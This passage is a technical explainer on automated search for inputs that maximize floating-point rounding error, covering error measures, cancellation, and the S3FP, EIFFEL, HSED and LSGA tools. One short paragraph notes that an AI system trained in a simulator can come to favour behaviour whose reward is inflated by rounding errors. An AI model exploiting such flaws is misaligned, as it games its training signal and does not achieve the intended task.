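# Search-based testing for inputs that maximize floating-point error

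## How floating-point error arises and why it has to be searched for

Most scientific and engineering software uses floating-point arithmetic to calculate with real numbers. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only some real numbers exactly and must round the rest to a nearby number that it can represent. The difference between the exact result and the stored one is the rounding error. For a single operation in the most common format, this error is about one part in 10¹⁶, and on most inputs the error of a whole calculation stays reasonably close to that. On some inputs, though, a few ordinary operations in a row magnify the error until few or none of the digits in the answer are right, and the program gives no warning. Search-based testing methods look for such inputs automatically. They run the code on many inputs, measure or estimate the error on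 each, and use the results to choose which inputs to try next.

### Number format and rounding

Most numerical programs use double precision, a 64-bit format that belongs to the IEEE 754 standard, the specification that nearly all processors follow. One bit holds the sign, 11 bits hold the exponent and 52 hold the significand (the digits of the number). For ordinary values the bits stand for

(−1)^S × 1.d₁d₂…d₅₂ × 2^E

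where S is the sign bit, the d's are binary digits and E is the stored exponent minus 1023. The leading 1 takes up no storage, which gives 53 binary digits of precision in all. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring doubles lie 2⁻⁵² apart, about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the gap doubles at every power of two. Around 10¹⁶ it is already 2, so odd integers of that size have no double of their own.

When an exact result falls between two neighbours, the default rule picks the nearer one, and in a tie the one whose last binary digit is 0. For the four basic operations and the square root, the standard requires the processor to return what it would have returned had it first computed the exact result and then rounded. In their survey of the subject, Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, write the consequence as a formula that most error analysis starts from:

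computed(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + ε), with |ε| ≤ 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶

The formula holds as long as the result is neither too large nor too small for the format. The largest finite double is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. A result beyond it overflows, and under the default rounding the processor returns infinity. An intermediate step can overflow even when the final answer would fit. In Boldo and colleagues' example, √(x² + y²) with x = 1.5 × 2⁵¹¹ and y = 2⁵¹², the exact answer is 5 × 2⁵¹⁰, but y² overflows and the program returns infinity. Operations with no meaningful answer, such as 0/0, ∞ − ∞ or the square root of a negative number, return NaN ("not a number"), and almost any later operation on a NaN gives NaN again. The standard calls overflow, underflow, division by zero, invalid operations and inexact results "floating-point exceptions".

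### Measuring the error

If f(x) is the exact result and f̂(x) is what the program returns, the absolute error is |f̂(x) − f(x)|, and the relative error is that value divided by |f(x)|. Researchers who study error search mostly use relative error because it does not depend on the scale of the answer. An input often counts as error-triggering once its relative error exceeds 0.1%.

Developers of numerical libraries prefer to measure error in ULPs, or units in the last place. One ULP is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers at a given magnitude. In double precision, an error of one ULP corresponds to a relative error between 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, depending on where the number sits between two powers of two. In *Detecting Floating-Point Errors via Atomic Conditions*, Zou, Zeng and colleagues (2020) point out that one ULP of the distance from the Sun to Neptune is less than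 a millimetre. They also checked the known errors of the basic functions (sine, logarithm and so on) in the GNU C Library, and found none above two ULPs on 64-bit Intel-type processors. The individual operations are therefore all accurate, so the large errors must come from how a program combines them.

Herbie, a tool that rewrites inaccurate expressions, uses a fourth measure, bits of error. If the computed value and the correctly rounded one are n places apart in an ordered list of all floating-point numbers, the error is log₂(n + 1) bits. The error is zero if the two values are the same, one bit if they are neighbours, and three bits if they are seven places apart. Herbie's *What is Error?* describes this figure as roughly the number of useless bits at the end of the result. In double precision, an error of 58 or 60 bits means that even the sign and exponent are wrong.

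Relative error can mislead a search that tries to maximize it, because a harmless discrepancy can produce an enormous relative error when the exact result is nearly zero. When the exact result is zero, relative error is undefined. *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* (2026) records a relative error of 1.15 × 10¹⁸ for a routine that computes a weighted deviation, and traces it to a near-zero denominator in the error formula. One remedy is to set a minimum value for the denominator. In *Efficient Search for Inputs Causing High Floating-point Errors* (2014), Chiang, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, who built the search tool S3FP, divide the error by the exact result or by 0.001, whichever is larger. This keeps the search away from meaningless maxima, but it can also hide large relative errors in very small results. If the exact answer is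 10⁻²⁰ and the program returns twice that, the ordinary relative error is 1, or 100%, while the adjusted error is 10⁻¹⁷. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how the caller uses the result.

### Condition numbers and cancellation

Some operations pass on the error in their inputs unchanged and others magnify it. The condition number measures by how much. Suppose the input x carries a small error Δx. Taylor's theorem gives

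f(x + Δx) = f(x) + f′(x)Δx + ½f″(x + θΔx)(Δx)²

for some θ between 0 and 1. Subtract f(x), divide by f(x), and multiply and divide the leading term by x:

|f(x + Δx) − f(x)| / |f(x)| = |Δx / x| · |x f′(x) / f(x)| + O((Δx)²)

The left side is the relative error of the output, and |Δx / x| is the relative error of the input. The factor between them, |x f′(x) / f(x)|, is the condition number.

It is easy to work out for single operations. Multiplication has condition number 1 in each operand, and the square root has ½, so neither can do harm. The logarithm has 1/|log x|, which grows without limit as x approaches 1. For a sum a + b the two condition numbers are |a / (a + b)| and |b / (a + b)|, and they become huge when a is close to −b, in other words when the program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Each operation in a program then transforms the error roughly as

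error out = condition number × error in + new rounding error

and since the last term is always tiny, large errors have to come from the first.

Cancellation is the loss of correct leading digits through subtraction. The subtraction itself is usually not the source of the error. If two floating-point numbers lie within a factor of two of each other, their difference is exactly representable and the processor computes it without rounding. The error comes from the operands, which were already inaccurate. Goldberg (1991), in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, shows this with three-digit decimal arithmetic and the expression b² − 4ac, for b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28. The exact value is 0.0292. But b² rounds to 11.2 and 4ac rounds to 11.1, so the computed difference is 0.1, more than three times the exact value. Since 11.2 − 11.1 is exactly 0.1, all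 of the error came from rounding b² and 4ac.

### One example, operation by operation

Zou, Zeng and colleagues trace the error in a four-line program that computes (1 − cos x)/x². The function approaches ½ as x approaches 0. At x = 10⁻⁷ its exact value is 0.499999999999999583, but the program returns 0.4996003610813205 in double precision.

| Operation | Computed value | Condition number | Relative error of the result |
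|---|---|---|---|
| v1 = cos(x) | 0.999999999999995004 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| v2 = 1 − v1 | 4.99600361 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| v3 = x · x | 9.99999999999999841 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 | 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| v4 = v2 / v3 | 0.499600361 | 1 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The exact cosine is very close to 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Doubles just below 1 are spaced in steps of 2⁻⁵³, so the cosine lies 45.036 steps below 1. The library returns the nearest double, 45 steps below. The relative error is 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is small even for a rounding error. The program then subtracts this result from 1. The subtraction is exact, but it gives 45 steps instead of 45.036, a relative error of 0.08%. The multiplication and division carry that error unchanged into the answer.

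The error comes from the way the program computes the function. The function's own condition number at this point is about x²/6, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, so errors in x barely affect its value. A different formula for the same function, ½(sin(x/2) / (x/2))², avoids the subtraction.

Nearby inputs can behave quite differently. At x = 1.005 × 10⁻⁷ the cosine lies about halfway between two doubles, and the relative error is 1.1%, more than thirteen times larger, although the condition number has hardly changed. The condition number measures how much the rounding error is magnified, but the size of that rounding error depends on how close the exact cosine is to a double. Just above x = 1.05 × 10⁻⁸ the program returns nearly 1, and just below it the program returns 0 because the cosine rounds to 1. Below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶² the square of x also rounds to zero, and the program returns NaN.

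### The search problem

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *A Genetic Algorithm for Detecting Significant Floating-Point Inaccuracies*, state the task as an optimization problem. For a program with M floating-point inputs, the goal is to find the combination of input values that maximizes the output's error, which is the distance between the program's result and the result in exact real arithmetic.

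To evaluate this objective, a tool needs the exact result or a close approximation of it. Tools usually get this reference value through shadow execution, which repeats each floating-point operation in higher precision and compares the two results (Chowdhary, 2022). The higher precision has to be chosen carefully, because a modest increase may not improve the result at all. *Automatically Improving Accuracy for Floating Point Expressions* (Panchekha, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of ((1 + xᵏ) − 1)/xᵏ at x = ½, whose exact value is 1. The computed value is 0 with fewer than k bits of precision and correct with k bits. Some of the paper's test expressions needed as many as 2,989 bits. A higher-precision run can also give a wrong reference value if the programmer wrote the code for one precision only.

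Shadow execution is slow. Zou, Zeng and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 100 times for 128-bit arithmetic, and Bao and Zhang (2013), in *On-the-fly Detection of Instability Problems in Floating-Point Program Execution*, give 167 to 1,016 times for an established high-precision tool. Because each input takes so long to test, a search can't waste many tries.

Ordinary software testing offers little help in choosing the inputs. Zou, Wang and colleagues demonstrate this with a short single-precision function F, which sets y to 8192, adds |x| to y 8192 times, divides y by 8192, and returns (0.125 + |x|) / (y − 0.875). In exact arithmetic, the final y equals 1 + |x|, so F returns 1 for every x. In single precision, the largest result is 1.0039062, and the error exceeds 0.0039 only when |x| lies between 0.0004874 and 0.0004883.

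The window is this narrow because of the loop. Single-precision numbers just above 8192 are 2⁻¹⁰ apart, or 0.000977. If |x| is less than half that gap, every addition rounds back to 8192 and the loop has no effect. F then returns 1 + 8|x|, and the error grows steadily until |x| reaches 0.000488, half the gap. Just above that, each addition rounds up by a whole gap, and the result is too small instead of too large.

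Testers often aim for branch coverage, meaning that the tests together take every branch in the code. F branches only on the sign of x, so the tests x = −1 and x = 1 cover every branch, and F returns exactly 1 on both.

How well random testing works depends on how the tester draws the numbers. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, about one draw in a million lands in F's window. If the tester draws random bit patterns instead, about one in 70,000 does, because floating-point numbers are denser near zero. There are as many of them between ½ and 1 as between 1 and 2, and in double precision only about 0.1% of the values between 0 and 1 lie above ½, according to Herbie's documentation. For (1 − cos x)/x², uniform draws between −1 and 1 find a relative error above 0.1% at most once in three million tries, whereas nearly half of all double-precision bit patterns represent numbers so close to zero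 that the program returns 0 or NaN when the exact value is about ½. So large errors are not always rare, and a method that finds them immediately in one function may practically never find them in another.

Trying every input is possible only for small formats. Boldo and colleagues recommend it for 32-bit functions of one variable, which have about four billion inputs. A double-precision function of one variable has 2⁶⁴ input bit patterns, and testing them all at a billion per second would take over 580 years.

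Bao and Zhang's work is the most frequently cited evidence that few inputs cause significant errors in the output. Their method classified over 99.999996% of the inputs of the programs they studied as stable, but it counted an execution as unstable only if rounding changed a discrete value, such as which branch the program took or which array element it read. In their small example, a program computes (x − 1)⁴ in expanded form and tests the result against a threshold. Among 10¹⁴ evenly spaced inputs between 1.84 and 1.85, about 3 billion gave the wrong outcome in single precision and 8 did in double precision. Higher precision greatly reduced the number of bad inputs but did not eliminate them, and those that remained were much harder to hit by chance.

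An optimizer can find inputs that cause large floating-point error even when nobody is looking for them. Panchekha and colleagues note that physical simulators are floating-point programs. When an AI system trains in one, the training procedure favours behaviour that earns a high reward. If rounding in the simulator inflates the reward for some behaviour, training will favour that behaviour, much as an error-search tool favours inputs with larger errors.

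### Lower and upper limits on the error

If the reference value is right, an input found by search proves that the program's error can be at least as large as the one measured. Chiang and colleagues therefore describe S3FP's results as guaranteed lower bounds on a program's imprecision. The input also gives the developer a concrete case to step through in a debugger. However, no search can establish that a larger error doesn't exist. *On Sound Relative Error Bounds for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2017) notes that testing in general covers a limited number of executions, so it cannot prove a bound that holds for all of them.

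Static analysis examines the program without running it and derives an upper limit on the error that holds for every input in a given range. A low limit shows that the error is small throughout the range, but the developer learns little from a high one, since the program may be faulty or the analysis may be coarse. Zou, Wang and colleagues report that even the best analysis available to them usually gave limits several orders of magnitude above the actual error, and sometimes infinite ones.

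A small comparison by Chiang and colleagues shows where the coarseness comes from. They compared three tools, each using a different approach. Gappa uses interval arithmetic, which replaces every quantity with a range. SmartFloat uses affine arithmetic, which also tracks quantities that depend on the same input. The third tool, which they built themselves, encodes the program and its rounding as a logical formula and passes that to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values satisfies a formula. The table gives each tool's upper limit on the relative error.

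| Program | Gappa | SmartFloat | SMT encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three inputs, added and subtracted in a roundabout order | infinite | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Sum of eight inputs, with a condition on their range | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | could not use the condition | no answer in an hour |
| (x + y)/(x − y), with x at least y + 0.1 and y ≥ 0 | no usable limit | no usable limit | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| DQMOM, a routine from real scientific code | 7.3 × 10⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | no answer in an hour |

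The limit in the first row is infinite because interval arithmetic overestimates the range of the result. The program takes three inputs between 1 and 2, forms x₀ + x₁ − x₂ and the two similar combinations, and adds them up. The total equals x₀ + x₁ + x₂, which lies between 3 and 6. Interval arithmetic treats the three combinations as independent, gives each the range 0 to 3, and puts the total between 0 and 9. This range includes zero, and relative error is divided by the exact result, so the error has no finite limit. On DQMOM, the Direct Quadrature Method of Moments, both Gappa and SmartFloat put the output within ±9 × 10¹⁰. The SMT encoding found ±9 × 10⁵, which matched a calculation by hand, but then ran out of time on the error.

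Four programs and three tools are a small sample, and static analysis has improved since 2014. *Satire* (2025) reports tighter error bounds than the earlier tools FPTaylor and Rosa, and on larger programs. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) describes NumFuzz, a tool that analyses small programs in milliseconds. Its relative-error bounds hold for all positive inputs, assuming no overflow or underflow, whereas Gappa and FPTaylor require the user to supply an input range. Loops are still a serious obstacle. Bounding a loop's error generally requires a property that remains true on every pass under rounded arithmetic, and *Satire*'s method is for programs without loops.

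## S3FP: narrowing input ranges towards the largest error

S3FP looks for a program's largest error by narrowing the ranges from which it draws inputs. Chiang and colleagues built four search methods into the tool. Their own method, Binary Guided Random Testing (BGRT), repeatedly halves every input's range and each time keeps the halves in which it measured the largest error.

### One round of the search

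The user first gives every input variable a starting range. To rate a set of ranges, S3FP draws k random inputs from it, performs a shadow execution on each, and takes the largest of the k errors as the rating. A round of BGRT then has these steps:

1. Cut every range at its midpoint.
2. Form two candidates, one from all the upper halves and one from all the lower halves.
3. Divide the variables at random into two groups. Form two more candidates by combining the upper halves of one group with the lower halves of the other, and the reverse. Repeat this step a set number of times, with a new division each time.
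4. Rate every candidate. The one with the largest error supplies the ranges for the next round.
5. With a certain probability, drop these ranges and go back to the starting ones.

Chiang and colleagues illustrate the halving with three variables: I₀ between −1 and 1, I₁ between 0.1 and 0.2, and I₂ between −0.2 and −0.1. If the random division puts I₀ and I₂ in one group and I₁ in the other, the round has four candidates.

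| Candidate | I₀ | I₁ | I₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All upper halves | 0 to 1 | 0.15 to 0.2 | −0.15 to −0.1 |
| All lower halves | −1 to 0 | 0.1 to 0.15 | −0.2 to −0.15 |
| I₀ and I₂ upper, I₁ lower | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.15 | −0.15 to −0.1 |
| I₀ and I₂ lower, I₁ upper | −1 to 0 | 0.15 to 0.2 | −0.2 to −0.15 |

Suppose the program adds the three inputs. Its relative error is largest where the sum is close to zero. In the first two candidates, the sum reaches zero only at one corner, where I₀ = 0, I₁ = 0.15 and I₂ = −0.15. In the other two, the sum is zero along a surface, so random draws are much more likely to give a sum near zero, and BGRT will usually pick one of these two candidates.

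Three variables allow eight combinations of halves, and this round rated four. One it left out, the upper half of I₀ with the lower halves of the other two, would have been better still, because a random draw from it is about twice as likely to give a sum near zero. With 960 variables, there are 2⁹⁶⁰ combinations, so a round can try only a tiny fraction.

The ranges shrink in every round. BGRT takes the best of the new candidates even if all rate lower than the ranges they came from, and only a restart can undo a bad choice. This works well when the error rises steadily in one direction, as it does for (1 − cos x)/x² as x approaches zero. From a starting range of 0 to 1, BGRT should choose the lower half in nearly every round, and after 23 rounds the range is 0 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, where errors above 0.1% are common.

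### Why a few samples can be enough

BGRT assumes that inputs with large errors lie close together and that a handful of samples is enough to identify the ranges that contain them. Chiang and colleagues support both assumptions with DQMOM, the routine from a combustion simulation that the static analysis tools had struggled with. They gave it nine inputs, six between 0 and 1 and three between −1 and 1. They picked two "good" and two "bad" sets of narrower ranges and measured the largest relative error in each.

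| Executions | Starting ranges | Bad set 1 | Good set 1 | Bad set 2 | Good set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.3 × 10⁻³ |

Ten executions in either good set found a larger error than a thousand over the starting ranges. In the bad sets, a million executions found a smaller error than ten did over the starting ranges. Each good set fills only about one eight-billionth of the starting region, so a million uniform draws would probably miss it.

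These sets are extremes, however. The candidates in an early round of BGRT are far larger and probably differ much less from one another, so ten samples will not always rank them correctly. The clustering has some independent support. While preparing their 2015 genetic algorithm, Zou and colleagues found that in four library functions the inputs with large errors had exponents in a narrow band, although their significands could take almost any value.

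### The comparison with three other searches

Chiang and colleagues compared BGRT with three alternatives. Unguided random testing draws every input from the starting ranges. Iterated local search moves from one set of ranges to similar sets. Particle swarm optimization keeps a group of sets and uses their ratings to choose the next group. The 48 experiments used eight single-precision programs: three ways of summing a list of numbers, DQMOM, a fast Fourier transform (FFT), matrix multiplication, and the LU and QR factorizations of a matrix.

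| Search | Found the largest error | Beat unguided random testing |
|---|---|---|
| BGRT | 39 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| Iterated local search | 5 | 32 |
| Unguided random testing | 3 | – |
| Particle swarm | 1 | 22 |

Particle swarm did worse than random testing more often than it did better, so guidance alone doesn't explain BGRT's success. Chiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrowing. When the other two guided methods find a promising set of ranges, they try a similar set next, whereas BGRT searches within the set it has found.

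The next table gives the largest relative errors each method found with a million shadow executions. The summation programs had 2,048 inputs and DQMOM had 960.

| Program | Run | Random | BGRT | Local search | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sum (adds in pairs) | 1 | 0.014 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| | 2 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.080 | 0.27 |
| Imbalanced sum (adds one at a time) | 1 | 0.11 | 44 | 0.50 | 0.052 |
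| | 2 | 0.32 | 13 | 0.053 | 0.94 |
| Kahan sum (corrects for rounding) | 1 | 0.0036 | 0.27 | 0.025 | 0.0086 |
| | 2 | 0.031 | 0.30 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| DQMOM | 1 | 0.0089 | 6.03 | 0.047 | 0.010 |
| | 2 | 0.0024 | 1.82 | 0.0076 | 0.0060 |

In the first DQMOM run, BGRT found an error about 680 times as large as the one random testing found. The program's result was off by six times the size of the exact answer, or six times 0.001 if the exact answer was smaller than that. BGRT's advantage varies widely. On the balanced sum, its error was 69 times as large as random testing's in the first run and 2.2 times as large in the second, mostly because random testing happened to find a larger error the second time. Two runs per program are too few to tell how large the advantage usually is.

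BGRT won all 34 experiments on summation, DQMOM, LU and matrix multiplication, but lost five of six on the FFT, all to iterated local search, and four of eight on QR. Some of the QR figures are doubtful. Several of the largest, including particle swarm's only win, are almost exactly 2, which is the relative error of an answer with the right magnitude but the wrong sign. The factors in a QR factorization are unique only up to sign, so the two precisions may have returned different but equally valid answers. LU has a similar ambiguity, but Chiang and colleagues avoided the problem there by multiplying the factors back together before comparing.

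The 48 experiments also amount to fewer than 48 independent comparisons. Many repeat the same program and input size, once with a limit of one hour and once with a limit on the number of executions, and several results agree to the last digit under both limits. Chiang (2016), in *Efficient floating-point error testing and rigorous mixed precision tuning*, nevertheless describes BGRT as returning higher errors than the three alternatives in all benchmarks, which the 2014 figures do not fully support. However, when Chiang and colleagues had the search maximize absolute error instead of relative error, BGRT still beat random testing in 13 of 16 comparisons, so small denominators cannot account for all of its lead.

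BGRT has little time to guide its search when programs are very large. On an FFT with 524,288 inputs, an hour allowed only about 850 executions, and random testing found a slightly larger error than BGRT (5.0 × 10⁻⁷ against 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ in the first run). Size alone does not explain this, because LU on a 1,200 × 1,200 matrix has 1.44 million inputs, yet BGRT reached an error of 0.053 in 1,440 executions, while random testing reached 0.0008 in 1,630.

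### How close the search comes to the maximum

A proven upper limit on the rounding error shows how far S3FP's largest error could be from the true maximum, which a comparison with random testing can't show. Solovyev, Jacobsen and colleagues (2015), in *Rigorous Estimation of Floating-Point Round-off Errors with Symbolic Taylor Expansions*, compared such limits with S3FP's results on 18 small programs. Their static analysis tool, FPTaylor, expresses the rounding error as a formula in the inputs and computes a guaranteed upper limit on it. The limits were 1.1 to 3.5 times the largest errors S3FP found. Solovyev and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison on 24 programs in an extended article of the same title, and the factor fell to between 1.02 and 1.90.

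The true maximum lies between the two figures, so on these programs S3FP found at least half of it. The result can depend heavily on the search run. For "azimuth", a formula from NASA's World Wind mapping software, the upper limit hardly changed between the two articles, but S3FP's largest error rose from 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the earlier run had found less than 40% of an error the tool could reach.

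These programs are easy to search, with at most six inputs and no absolute error above 10⁻⁸. They don't test whether S3FP can find a narrow error peak in a program with hundreds of inputs, and a tight upper limit on the error is rarely available for such programs.

### What the user has to decide

Chiang and colleagues chose S3FP's search parameters by hand, including k and the number of random divisions per round. They also hand-picked the parameters for the two rival guided methods, and they acknowledge that other settings could change the ranking of the methods. The user supplies the starting ranges, and S3FP searches only within them. If those ranges include values that the program never receives in practice, the search may report an error that doesn't matter.

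Cutting a range at its midpoint also neglects small numbers. The midpoint of the range from 2 to 32 is 17, but half of the floating-point numbers in the range lie between 2 and 8. Chiang and colleagues tried splitting ranges so that each half held the same number of floating-point numbers, but the results were inconclusive. FPTaylor's optimizer also splits ranges, and Solovyev and colleagues found that it performed better when it split them where the exponent changes.

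Most of the programs return an array or matrix, but the experiments measured the error of only one element. Chiang and colleagues picked an element that takes the most operations to compute, expecting it to have the largest error, so they would have missed a larger error elsewhere. According to its documentation, the released version of *S3FP* lets users choose the error of the first or last element, or the sum, maximum or average error over all elements. It can also search for inputs on which rounding changes a discrete result.

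The 2014 experiments used a minimum denominator of 0.001, but in the released version this minimum is optional and set to zero by default. The documented formula also divides by the program's result instead of the exact one. If a program wrongly returns zero, the relative error is therefore infinite by default, whereas the usual definition gives 1. Figures from different users of S3FP may therefore not be comparable.

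The user also has to write the high-precision version of the program. Chiang and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic as the reference for 32-bit LU, QR and matrix multiplication programs, and 128-bit arithmetic for the other programs. The 64-bit format has 29 extra binary digits of precision, which is usually plenty. But the search selects for inputs that magnify rounding errors most, and the reference value is also least reliable for those inputs.

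### EIFFEL: predicting where the bad ranges lie

BGRT spends its executions on one shrinking region at a time. In 2023 Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *EIFFEL*, proposed sampling a small part of the domain thoroughly and predicting from it where large errors occur in the rest. Their example is 1/(√(x+1) + √x) for x between 0 and 100,000. EIFFEL handles it as follows:

1. Measure the error in ULPs at 500,000 evenly spread inputs between 0 and 100.
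2. Keep only the largest error from each group of 500 neighbouring inputs, which leaves about 1,000 points.
3. Group these points with DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that joins points into a cluster where they lie densely together. EIFFEL sets the algorithm's two parameters itself, by increasing them until the number of clusters stays the same three times in a row.
4. If there are at least three clusters, take the position of the peak in each and fit a geometric sequence, xᵢ = x₁ · qⁱ⁻¹.
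5. Continue the sequence to the end of the domain, place a narrow range around each predicted peak, and measure the errors there.

With one or two clusters, EIFFEL reports the largest error from the first step. For expressions with several variables, it fits the sequence along one variable at a time.

In the example there are three clusters below 100, and the sequence predicts five more ranges up to 100,000. Zhang and colleagues based the geometric sequence on observation. They say it lacks a theoretical foundation, and suspect a connection with measuring error in ULPs. A short calculation supports this suspicion. For large x the function is about 1/(2√x), so it halves whenever x grows fourfold. The same relative error amounts to nearly twice as many ULPs just below a power of two as just above it. The error in ULPs therefore rises and falls once for every fourfold increase in x, which gives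 a geometric sequence with q = 4. The function 1/√x − 1/√(x+1) shrinks roughly as x^(−3/2), so it halves whenever x grows by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 1.59, which is the ratio Zhang and colleagues measured.

If this is right, some of the predicted peaks come from the unit of measurement and are harmless. The published results fit this, since EIFFEL extrapolated on 42 of its 70 test expressions, and in 14 of those 42 the largest relative error it found was below 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, the size of a few ordinary rounding errors.

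Zhang and colleagues emphasize that EIFFEL returned an error for all 70 expressions, while S3FP returned nothing for 27. They report that EIFFEL usually found the larger error, but they don't give S3FP's figures for most of the other expressions. In EIFFEL's worst case against S3FP, it found an error of 4.0 × 10⁻⁹, while S3FP found one of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. EIFFEL took 161 seconds on average, which they call a 22-fold speedup, but S3FP always uses its whole time budget, which they had set to an hour.

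EIFFEL's best result was a relative error of 2.6 × 10⁵ on an expression where S3FP found 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is one of seven expressions for which Zhang and colleagues had moved the end of the domain to an input already found by ATOMU, the search tool of Zou, Zeng and colleagues that uses condition numbers. EIFFEL samples the outermost range when errors grow steadily across the domain, so on these expressions it was bound to search where the error was large.

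The ranges also help with repair. Herbie rewrites an expression differently for different parts of its domain, but it samples only 8,000 inputs, so it can miss a part where the error is large. Adding EIFFEL's ranges as input reduced the maximum error of Herbie's rewritten expressions by a further 3.35 bits on average and by up to 53.3 bits.

### HSED and the problem of narrow peaks

The same group also built HSED, described in *Hierarchical search algorithm for error detection in floating-point arithmetic expressions* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which narrows the search by adding binary digits to the input. HSED first tests every double in the range whose significand is zero after the tenth binary digit. There are only 13,603 of these between 0.01 and 100. If the worst error is at least 100 ULPs, HSED keeps that input's leading digits, tries every setting of the next 13, and then draws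 100,000 random settings of the remaining 29. Otherwise, the worst of these inputs may not be near the largest error, so the search starts with random inputs of 23 digits instead.

The HSED paper reports that HSED beat S3FP on 27 of 32 single-variable expressions, but S3FP returned no result for 14 of those 27. Some of the other S3FP figures look wrong. For (1 − cos x)/x² between 0.01 and 100, S3FP's largest relative error was 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ on every budget. About one random input in 22 from that range has a cosine above 0.99, where rounding the cosine can by itself cause an error of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so even unguided sampling should have found a larger error. The reported figure would be expected if the high-precision version had called the ordinary double-precision cosine, because both versions would then have made the same mistake. S3FP also generates only 32-bit inputs, which puts it at a disadvantage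 on double-precision programs. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against BGRT.

HSED and EIFFEL both have trouble with very narrow error peaks, such as those around a point where the function is zero. One test expression is a polynomial that approximates the sine and is zero near x = −3.0786. ATOMU found an input there with a relative error of 1.39. EIFFEL came within 0.00005 of that input, but the largest error it found was 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, and HSED's was 2.1 × 10⁻¹². Near such a point the relative error grows in inverse proportion to the distance, so a search has to get many orders of magnitude closer. BGRT could do so in principle, since each halving brings it closer, but near 3 the 32-bit inputs that S3FP uses are 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, which limits how close it can get. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematically-Guided Detection of Floating-Point Errors*, criticize existing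 searches in general because they can come close to an error-triggering input and still miss it.

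## LSGA: a genetic algorithm, and false errors from its reference values

BGRT searches along the number line, halving a range at each step. LSGA (locality-sensitive genetic algorithm) instead works on the parts of the stored number, searching for an exponent that produces large errors and drawing the significand at random. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate inputs, favours the best as parents, and changes or combines these to produce new candidates. Zou, Wang and colleagues developed LSGA and used it to find what looked like very large errors in a widely used numerical library. Later checks showed that many of these errors came from faulty reference values, and that the library's answers on those inputs were accurate or nearly so.

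### Exponents and significands

Zou and colleagues based the design on a small study of four functions from the GNU Scientific Library (GSL), a collection of numerical routines for C. The four were a Bessel function, a Legendre function, the cosine integral and the error function erf. They measured relative error with FPDebug, a tool that performs shadow execution on compiled programs. For each function, they combined each of three random significands with every possible exponent. They also combined each of two random exponents with 100,000 random significands.

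Changing only the exponent of an input changed the error by 4 to 18 orders of magnitude, and changing only the significand changed it by 5 to 9. But exponents that gave large errors were much rarer than significands that did. At most 0.1% of the exponents, or about two of the 2,047 available, gave an error within a factor of 100 of the largest, compared with at least 28% of the significands. Once a search has found one of these exponents, it should therefore need only a few random tries to find a significand that gives a large error.

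Two other observations suggested how to find the exponent. Exponents close to the bad ones often gave above-average errors, so a search could move gradually towards the worst. For erf, the error had a small peak near the stored exponent 1000 and a much larger one near 1023. The bad exponents also tended to lie around 1023, which is the middle of the exponent range and the stored exponent for numbers with magnitudes between 1 and 2.

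### How LSGA searches

For a function of one variable, LSGA works as follows:

1. Divide the exponent range into 100 intervals and draw one exponent from each. The intervals near the middle are a fifth as long as the others, so exponents there are five times as likely. Add a random sign and significand to each exponent.
2. Run the function on these 100 inputs in FPDebug and record the relative errors.
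3. Sort the inputs into groups whose errors differ by no more than a factor of 100. Choose the group with the largest errors with a probability of 60%. If it loses the draw, give the next group the same 60% chance, and so on. Pick a random input from the chosen group.
4. Add a small, normally distributed random number to its exponent, flip its sign with a probability of 10%, and give it a new random significand.
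5. Measure the error of the new input and add it to the population. The parent stays in the population too.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are 100 new inputs, and report the largest error.

The groups in step 3 replace roulette-wheel selection, a common method that picks each input with a probability proportional to its error. Errors in this problem differ by many orders of magnitude, so a single input with a very large error would become the parent almost every time. Before the search found such an input, those with slightly larger errors would be picked only slightly more often than the rest. The top group supplies 60% of the parents, the second 24% and the third about 10%, however much their errors differ.

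Most genetic algorithms also use crossover, which builds a new candidate from parts of two parents. Zou and colleagues left it out because they saw no sensible way to combine two exponents. They also used half of the executions on the initial population, far more than usual, because the main difficulty is finding inputs whose exponents are close to those that cause large errors.

LSGA never refines a significand, so it is poorly suited to finding the narrow error peaks around a function's zeros. A few dozen random significands will seldom come close enough to one.

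### The test on 154 library functions

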